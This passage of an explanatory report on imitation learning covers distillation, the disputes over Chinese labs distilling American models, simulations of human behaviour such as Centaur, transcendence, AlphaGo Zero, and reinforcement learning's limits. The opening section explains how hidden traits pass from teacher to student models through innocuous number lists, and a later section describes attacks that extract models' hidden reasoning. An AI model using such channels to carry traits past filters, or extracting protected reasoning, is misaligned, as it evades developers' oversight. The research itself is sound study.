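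The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models. It also disappeared when the researchers put the lists in the student's prompt instead of training it on them. Both results count against the idea that the numbers contain a code for "owl" that a clever reader could decipher.

A short calculation shows what happens instead. Let teacher and student both start with parameters *θ*₀, and let the owl training move the teacher a small distance *ε* in a direction Δ. On any input *x*, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *εJ*Δ, where *J* is the table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's on that input moves the student's parameters by

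$$\eta\,J^{\top}(\varepsilon J \Delta)$$

where *η* is the size of the step. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta\,\varepsilon\,J^{\top} J \Delta\big) = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The result can't be negative, whatever the input is. Learning to continue number lists as the teacher does therefore moves the student's parameters in the direction the teacher's moved when it learned to love owls, or at worst doesn't move them the opposite way. The argument fails if the student started with different parameters, because its *J* would then be unrelated to the teacher's. The argument also covers only small steps, so it helps explain the experiments but doesn't predict how strong the effect will be.

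Cloud and colleagues found the same thing in a small network that reads handwritten digits. They gave it three extra outputs that had no meaning and trained the teacher to read digits as usual. They then trained a student to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. When the student started with the teacher's initial weights, it correctly recognised more than half of real digits, without having seen a digit or a label in training.

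How much a learner can infer from a record of behaviour depends on what it already shares with the source, as it did for Moore's boxes and their limited number of states. If a student model has the same starting point as its teacher, a list of numbers from the teacher contains information about every trait that training has given the teacher. A student with a different starting point can't learn those traits from the list. A company that distils a rival's model into its own base model can therefore expect to get little beyond what the text shows. But a company that distils one version of its own model into the next may pass on traits that it has tried to filter out.

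### The dispute over Chinese models

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission and on an industrial scale. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax, concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and long multi-step tasks. According to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026), Anthropic attributed a further 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in September. At the end of that month, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI made a related accusation about attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. US authorities also publicly accused Chinese companies of the same practice that month.

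For comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train R1's students, and Muennighoff and colleagues used 1,000. Not every exchange is a usable example, but Moonshot and MiniMax would have had more than enough to affect the later stages of training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have been a modest set. Anthropic says that in some of those exchanges DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A model trained this way improves its own answers using a stronger model's grades, which isn't imitation in the strict sense.

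The accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also supports export controls on advanced chips and presents its findings as an argument for them, writing that the rapid progress of Chinese labs depends "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The accused companies have said little. Moonshot and Z.AI, another Chinese developer, did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions in November. DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation by OpenAI in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025. It said that it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it used contained some.

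*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, reports that Chinese regulators gave a fuller defence when US officials raised the matter in July. They called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found distillation in ordinary industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples for an Alibaba model. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

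People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, counts distillation among the factors that will let China remain "an even faster follower". Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to establish how much distillation adds before they restrict models further. The version on LawAI's website also rejects "theft" as an inaccurate description of distillation.

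None of them offers a measurement, and the experiments suggest that a percentage would be hard to define. After training on the same 817 solutions, one model scored 57% on a competition and an older one scored about 10%. Neither the solutions nor the better base model would have achieved much alone, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the 57% came from the solutions. If Chinese developers have built strong base models and then trained them further on traces from American models, the official and the insiders could both be describing the same models accurately. The evidence does count against the stronger claim that distillation could replace building a good base model, because weak base models trained this way have copied their teachers' style and little else.

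Developers have also tried to reduce the supply of outputs that imitators can collect. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a matching figure for reasoning in particular, "10 to 100 times lower". In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei.

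Some effects appeared within weeks. Z.AI had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Constantin relates that a person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work too, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta. Both accounts are anonymous. New American limits on overseas computing power also took effect on 19 November, which will make it hard to attribute later delays to either cause. Still, the reported delays and Moonshot's switch to other models suggest that both companies needed the outputs of other companies' models.

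A missed date shows dependence but not its extent. In the same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design makes GLM-5.4 perform like models three or four times that size. If so, its engineers can still make progress of their own while the larger model is delayed, though outsiders can't tell how much of the existing model's ability came from the outputs of American models.

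## Copying human behaviour from experiments and interviews

Psychologists who train a language model on human behaviour want it to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their right answers, whereas a company that distils a rival's model wants only the right answers. The psychologists' model should forget what people forget and make the same bad choices. Researchers could then use it in place of volunteers while planning an experiment. Some also hope it will help explain the mind, although a model can predict people's behaviour well without working like a person.

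### Ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues describe the best-known attempt, a model called Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text. Each document contains one participant's instructions, then every situation, choice and outcome in their session. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They then fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, ignoring its errors on the rest of the text.

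They trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the others. The score is the average cross-entropy loss per choice, using natural logarithms rather than base 2. A score of 0.44 corresponds to giving the participant's actual choice a typical probability of 64%, and 0.56 to 57%. For comparison, they used 14 standard models from psychology and statistics, such as one that raises or lowers its estimate of an option's value after each reward.

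| Test (lower scores are better) | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Standard cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The experiment in the second row used a game about magic carpets instead of one about spaceships and planets. In the third row, random guessing would score 1.10, so the cognitive model was barely better than chance. The researchers had fitted that model to a game with two machines. The training data included no experiments on logical reasoning.

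The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older models. Psychologists usually fit these models to each person separately, but here each model used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could adapt to a participant using their earlier choices.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen models smaller than Centaur on Psych-101 and found that 0.6 billion parameters could be enough to match Centaur on new participants. All fourteen predicted the experiments they were trained on better than the best model without such training. Only three did so on 18 new experiments, where the larger models had a clear advantage. More participants of the same kind would add little, so Oh and Gobet think the range of experiments is what limits these models.

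### Running the copy alone

In these tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time and always saw the person's actual earlier choices. To replace a volunteer, it would have to produce the whole session itself. Binz and colleagues tested this on three tasks. In one, with two slot machines, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points and people earned 52.78. It also seemed to explore unfamiliar options about as much as people did.

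*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) is more critical of Centaur. In one of its tests, one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the rates swap after 50 turns. A model that just repeats the previous choice, like the driving models with the copycat problem, predicts most turns correctly but never switches machines when it plays alone. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the choices in this task, which came from a simple learning program standing in for people. But when Centaur played alone, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end.

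Namazova and colleagues also repeated the task on which Centaur had earned a human-like score. The task was designed to measure how much more people explore when they have six choices left than when they have one, and Centaur didn't reproduce this difference. Binz and colleagues had compared total rewards and a fitted measure of exploration, so Centaur may match people's totals without matching how their choices change during a session. Centaur also made far more errors than people do on a card-sorting test that was absent from its training, in which the rule changes without warning.

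### A memory of 256 digits

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his team tested Centaur for behaviour that no person could produce. O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news story for *Science*, reports that they got Centaur to recall up to 256 digits, whereas people can commonly remember about seven. They could also prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond, far less time than a signal takes to travel from a person's eye to their hand. Peters (2025), in *Large-scale models*, a lecture summarising the team's paper, says that Centaur recalled lists of up to 64 items perfectly and that it remembered either a whole list or none of it, whereas people usually forget some of the items.

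Centaur had nevertheless fitted human memory better than the cognitive models did on the list lengths used in its tests. It probably lacks a human memory limit because every digit stays in the text it is reading, and a transformer can look back at any of them. Training on people's mistakes can teach it to make similar mistakes on similar lists, but doesn't give it a memory store that fills up. A person's limit comes from how human memory works, so it applies to every list, including lengths nobody has tested.

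Reaction times show the same gap. Binz and colleagues used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice to predict nearly 4 million human response times, and it predicted them better than the cognitive models' uncertainty did (*R*² of 0.87 against 0.77). Centaur had therefore learned a good deal about which decisions take people longer. But any response time it writes is just generated text, and nothing in the network sets a minimum for it.

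In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) make the objection general. A serious theory of memory rules out some possibilities, such as memories that get easier to retrieve as time passes. A model trained with Centaur's method on data showing that pattern would fit them as readily as it fits real data. However, Binz and colleagues report that in a set of economic games, Centaur predicted people's responses with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's with only 35%. This is evidence that training made this particular model more specific to humans, but it doesn't answer Orr and colleagues' complaint that all of the specificity came from the data.

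### "Always output J"

Other critics suspected that Centaur hardly used the content of the experiments. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which it did best and replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, whatever else the text said. Centaur still predicted the participants better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the participant's past choices, it still beat the cognitive models on two of the four. Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on superficial statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) reached a similar conclusion, and found that Centaur did worse than cognitive models on some other tasks when they removed the past choices.

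The false instruction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text after it still showed a participant who often pressed other keys. A good predictor should infer that this person is not following the rule. Centaur's task is to predict the participant, so following the instruction would have made its predictions worse. Its accuracy also fell significantly in every altered condition, as Liu and Ding acknowledge.

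Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on their own smaller models. In 27 experiments, they kept the past choices and the text format but replaced what participants saw and the feedback they got with placeholders. The models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and performed below chance. So these models can't have relied on past choices alone, though past choices clearly help.

### Prediction and explanation

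Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that even a copy with human limits might explain nothing. Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which agree on the time but work differently inside. There is some evidence that the match in behaviour is easy to achieve. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models a description of the spaceship task without training them on people's choices. Some fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did. Models without such training also reproduced much of the correspondence with brain scans that Binz and colleagues reported. If several different systems fit equally well, the fit can't show which of them works like a brain.

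Binz and colleagues claimed less than some of these criticisms suggest, at least in the published version. They call Centaur a computational model and leave turning it into a theory as the next step. They also showed how an opaque predictor could help with that step, using an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability:

1. They asked one of the models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 to describe the participants' strategy. It suggested that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties.
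2. They turned this into a formula, which scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5, so the formula was missing something predictable.
3. They looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the formula didn't. In these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.
4. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two considerations. The new formula scored 71.7, and a person can read it.

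Centaur helped the researchers see how much was left to explain and where to look, although it explained nothing itself here. Oh and Gobet recommend using it similarly, to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable at all. They would trust that estimate only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

### Two hours with an interviewer

Centaur's only information about a participant is their earlier choices in the same session. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to copy particular people. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants then filled in questionnaires, including the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and did so again two weeks later. To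 simulate someone, the researchers gave a language model that person's interview, their other survey answers or both, and asked it to answer as that person would.

According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), Park and colleagues originally found in 2024 that the interview-based copies reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own. They have since revised their paper and now use a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last two columns below are calculated from their accuracy figures.

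| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Relative to people's own consistency | Share of the possible gain over the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Age, sex, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
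| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%, so a figure like 85% is further from a complete copy than it sounds. The last column better measures how much a copy captures about the individual. By that measure, demographic facts are almost useless and a long interview gets halfway to a complete copy.

The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentioned studying full time probably had no supervisor at work. The model therefore combined what the person had said with general knowledge about people. Removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only to 67.1%.

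### Right about the group, wrong about the person

Researchers often use simulated people to estimate averages, such as the share of voters who support a policy. Accuracy on averages is weak evidence that a model can predict individuals' answers. Suppose 60% of a sample would answer yes to a question. A model that answers yes for a random 60% of them gets the average right but predicts only about 52% of the individual answers correctly. If it instead answered yes for everyone, it would predict 60% of the individual answers correctly but estimate the share of yes answers at 100%.

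For answers on a scale, let *σ* be the spread (standard deviation) of people's answers, *s* the spread of their copies' answers, and *r* the correlation between the two across people. If the copies get the average right, their mean squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + s^2 - 2r\sigma s$$

Predicting the average for everyone makes *s* zero and gives an error of *σ*². The copies do better than that only if *r* is greater than *s*/(2*σ*). With a correlation of 0.2, copies whose answers vary as much as people's have an error of 1.6*σ*², which is 60% higher than the error from predicting the average. A model can reduce its error by making its copies more alike, but then the simulated population is too uniform.

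*Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered over 500 questions. It was made for building "digital twins", which are language models prompted with one person's answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) put new questions to such twins and to the people themselves, and found only a weak correlation between their answers, about 0.2 on average.

How accurate a twin appears also depends on which correlation is used. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes between correlating twins' answers with people's answers on one question and correlating one twin's answers with its own person's across many questions. The second correlation can be high even for a twin given no information about its person, because nearly everyone agrees with some statements and hardly anyone agrees with others. *Large Language Models as Digital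 Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, warns that "low average error is not, by itself, evidence of individualized behavior". Many of the models it tested made predictions close to those they would have made for anybody. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

Park and colleagues found that a copy of a person based on demographic facts agreed with that person 61% of the time and with a generic simulation 75% of the time. A copy given the person's interview and survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. A simulation given rich information about someone can therefore partly reproduce their opinions.

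Copies can also reproduce the relative sizes of group effects while getting their actual sizes wrong. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both the participants and their copies. The best-informed copies largely reproduced which experiments had larger effects (a correlation of 0.92, though from only five experiments), but they typically exaggerated the effects almost fivefold. The number of volunteers needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a researcher who planned a study from these copies might recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

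### When the person has to decide something new

The interviews did not help predict how participants played five economic games for real money. In these games, participants decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, copies based on demographic facts were off by 0.27 on average, and those with the interview and survey answers by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Training a model on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24, but that model predicted the same choice for nearly everyone.

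When a copy of a person answers survey questions about religion or the police, it can stay close to what the person said in the interview. In a game, it has to infer what they would do when generosity costs them money, and people's descriptions of themselves may be a poor guide to that. Park and colleagues suggest asking participants how they would divide money in hypothetical cases, which would bring the interviews closer to the games.

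The language model's own abilities also affect how a copy handles a new problem. The copies tended to choose more like someone maximising their earnings than real participants did, and the interviews didn't correct this. Centaur's perfect recall of long lists similarly comes from the underlying model's abilities. To predict how a particular person would handle an unfamiliar problem, a copy has to reproduce both what that person can work out and where they would stop. A language model that can solve the problem will often go further, unless the record shows that the person wouldn't.

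## How a copy can exceed those it copies

A simulated volunteer is useful only if it stops where the real person would stop. Most other builders would be glad if a copy went further than the people it learned from, and some copies do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give this a precise definition. Suppose that *k* sources produce outputs for the same kind of input, and that a model learns only to imitate them. Let *R* be the average reward on a set of test inputs, such as the share of questions answered correctly. The model *f̂* transcends its sources *f*₁, …, *f*ₖ if

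$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

It has to beat the best source, which is harder than beating the average one.

### A vote among the sources

A perfect imitator shouldn't be able to outperform the best of its sources. It assigns each output the average of the probabilities that its sources assign. If it then picks outputs with those probabilities, its average reward is the average of the sources' rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the case in which every source is equally likely to have answered any given input.

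But whoever runs the model can change how it picks. Language models have a setting called temperature. At temperature *τ*, a model picks an output with learned probability *q* with a chance proportional to

$$q^{1/\tau}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model samples outputs with the probabilities it learned. If it learned a probability of 60% for one answer and 40% for the only other, it gives the first about 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. Close to 0, it almost always gives the likeliest output. Lowering the temperature doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model hasn't learned anything more.

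When a model picks the most likely answer, it is in effect taking a vote among its sources. Suppose each source is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. A majority of three is right when all three are right (0.6³ = 21.6% of the time) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%), for a total of 64.8%. A majority of 11 is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. A model that imitated the same 101 sources at temperature 1 would be right only 60% of the time.

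Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained small transformers to predict the text of games from Lichess, a public chess server, and gave them the moves and results but no board or rules. They limited the training games to players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but they exceeded their sources only at low temperatures. On the usual scale, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000.

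The lower temperature helped most in a few positions. According to the chess program Stockfish, it raised the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. One would expect this if weak players mostly play sensibly and then blunder at a key moment. Different players blunder in different ways, so each blunder gets few votes.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. In support, they found that the stronger group's moves varied less, so a vote had less disagreement to remove. They could measure this only in positions that many games share, mainly openings and endgames. A simpler explanation would be that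 a network of this size can't get much beyond 1500 by learning from written moves, whoever played them.

### Three routes past the best source

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, treat the vote as one of three ways an imitator can exceed its sources, and call it skill denoising. The others are skill selection and skill generalisation. They tested all three on a large set of linked facts, structured like a real database but with fictional names so that a model couldn't know any of the facts beforehand. Simulated sources, each with its own mix of true and false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about the people and places in this set. The researchers then trained a language model on the paragraphs and asked it to complete the true facts.

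Denoising requires sources that write about the same things and make independent errors. In one experiment, 100 sources each knew a random fifth of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their writing got over 80% right. Most sources were wrong about any given fact, but the right answer needs only more votes than any single wrong answer. If 20 sources name the right country and the other 80 are spread over 40 wrong ones, the right country wins by about 20 votes to 2. But at a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of its sources.

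A vote can't remove an error that most of the sources share. Suppose that 60 of 100 sources believe the same myth and 40 know the truth. A model that imitates them at a temperature of 1 gives the right answer 40% of the time, but one that picks the most likely answer repeats the myth every time, and adding more sources that believe the myth doesn't help.

Selection can work even when most people are wrong about a subject, provided that those who understand it write most of the text about it. Take a lawyer and a cryptographer, each right on 90% of questions in their own field and 20% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, either of them scores 55%. A model that imitates both at a temperature of 1 scores as follows:

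| Share of the text on each subject that its expert wrote | Model's score |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 10% | 27% |

In the top row, the model exceeds both sources without a change in temperature. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that all sources are equally likely to answer each question.

Abreu and colleagues give a condition that two sources *a* and *b* must satisfy for this to happen. Let *r*ₓ be a source's expected reward on question *x*, and let *g*(*a* | *x*) be the probability that a text about *x* comes from *a*. Then

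$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

This condition means that the source that is better on a question must, on average, also write more about it. The model differs from *a* only when it answers as *b* would, so its advantage over *a* is the average of *g*(*b* | *x*)(*r*ₓ(*b*) − *r*ₓ(*a*)). Its advantage over *b* is the same expression with *a* and *b* exchanged. To outperform both sources, the model needs both advantages to be positive, and adding them gives the condition.

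Satisfying the condition doesn't guarantee success. If *a* is right 90% of the time on every subject, *b* is right 50% of the time, and *a* writes 90% of the text, the condition holds but the model scores 86%, which is worse than *a* alone.

In the experiments on selection, each source knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain subjects, but with enough sources the model became almost perfectly accurate. The researchers also varied how closely the sources kept to what they knew. At the loosest setting, a source that knew nothing about a subject wrote about it a fifth as often as a complete expert did. The model's accuracy improved steadily as the sources kept more closely to what they knew. Selection therefore fails where confident non-experts write most of the text, as in the bottom row of the table.

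Generalisation can let a model answer questions that no single source can. One source may record where a person was born, and another may record who founded that town. Neither is enough to work out who founded the person's birthplace, but a model that has learned both facts might do so. This requires the facts to fit together in some common structure, and the model to learn that structure instead of memorising each sentence separately.

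This route proved the hardest. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the single facts, which it learned almost perfectly, and on 80,000 two-step facts, each fully covered by at least one source. The model correctly answered 34% of two-step questions that needed facts from different sources. Statistical shortcuts, such as naming the most common answer of the right type, would have scored 20%. Adding more two-step examples steadily improved the result, but the sources contained a limited number of them. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%.

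When the model wrote down the intermediate answer first, it got over 60% right. Each step then required a fact that some source contained, so the model only had to select the right one. Distilled student models benefit from their teachers' reasoning traces partly for the same reason.

Even when generalisation works, it can combine only what the record contains. If a problem requires a method that no source has used, and that doesn't follow from the methods they did use, more accurate imitation won't supply it. Abreu and colleagues call finding such a method skill discovery and leave it outside their framework. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

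### Learning Go without human games

A player can discover a move that nobody has thought of by trying it and seeing who wins. The standard example is the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. One of its networks had learned to predict expert players' moves before it improved by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), left out the human games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned as follows:

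1. A neural network looks at a position and gives each move a probability. It also estimates who will win.
2. A search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, with 1,600 simulations for every move. It usually finds a stronger move than the network would have picked by itself.
3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict both the search's moves and the winner. The improved network then guides a stronger search, and the cycle repeats.

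Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, the network's loss on a position is

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Here *z* is the actual result, *v* is the network's estimate of it, and *π*ₐ and *p*ₐ are the probabilities that the search and the network assign to move *a*. The sum is the cross-entropy loss used in ordinary imitation. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learns by imitation, but its demonstrator is the same program with more time to look ahead, and this demonstrator improves whenever the network does.

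For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It started out stronger than the self-taught network and remained better at predicting what human professionals would play, but the self-taught network beat it within 24 hours of training. As with the driving model that could see the car's past path, the model that better predicted the people it copied performed worse at the task.

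After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same kind of algorithm but also learned from human games and used hand-made features. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard sequences that professionals play in the corners, then began to play variations unknown to professionals more often.

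Go suits this method unusually well, because a program can play millions of games at no risk and the rules always determine who won. Where practice is slow or risky, demonstrations can shorten it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a pure imitator of a flawed expert has no signal to correct the expert's mistakes. Their method follows the expert only while the expert seems a better guide than the learner's own experience. The learner can then surpass the expert, and in tests it earned up to 130% more reward than a standard reinforcement learner without demonstrations.

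### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems with checkable answers. Since 2025 researchers have disagreed about whether this creates new abilities, as it did in Go, or only makes the model better at using those it already had.

Much of the argument concerns a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* attempts include a success with probability

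$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models could solve nearly every problem that the trained models could.

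A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and that training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

To check whether lucky guesses had inflated the base models' results, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that a base model had solved in one set. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was properly reasoned. They also found that distillation works differently from reinforcement learning, since a teacher can supply methods that the student lacked. In their tests, a model distilled from R1 stayed clearly ahead of its base model however many attempts both had.

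Later measurements on released models mostly agree. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover in a 14-billion-parameter model and concludes that reinforcement learning "sharpens" a model's abilities but does not "expand" them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all of them within 64 attempts, but the paper also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning.

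Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the versions they started from and divided the gains in single-attempt scores into three parts: finishing within the length limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the earlier version had got wrong in all eight of its attempts. The third part never added more than 2.1 percentage points, and even that probably includes problems the earlier version could have solved with more than eight attempts. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of them held up on closer inspection. All the models had started from versions that already wrote long reasoning, so they may have had less left to gain.

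There is a simple reason why training might not reach new problems. In the usual method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's reward *r* with the group's average:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

The denominator is the spread of the rewards plus a tiny constant. Training makes attempts with a positive *Â* more likely and those with a negative *Â* less likely. If every attempt fails, every *Â* is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight contains a success less than 1% of the time.

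In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined reinforcement learning with a small amount of imitation. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

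Other researchers have seen models gain new abilities without a teacher, mainly in artificial tasks where the researchers control everything the model has seen. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch on chains of single steps that replace symbols according to fixed rules. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce long strings to one symbol, rewarding it only for the right final symbol. The harder strings could not be solved one rule at a time within the space allowed. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 14 of 80 problems and none of the 32 hardest, given 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts.

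The model did so by inventing valid shortcuts. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", then "bae" can become "a" in a single step. The training data contained no such combined steps. The model reused them on later problems and eventually used them more than the original rules.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first and then stopped improving. It produced plenty of shortcuts too, but many were invalid, because imitation copies everything in a successful attempt, including steps that didn't help. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. If a group contains *n* successes and *m* failures, and a certain step appears in *k*⁺ of the successes and *k*⁻ of the failures, training changes the likelihood of that step roughly in proportion to

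$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{m}$$

Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of 4 successes and 9 of 12 failures. Its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so reinforcement learning discourages the shortcut, whereas a model that imitates only the successes would learn to use it.

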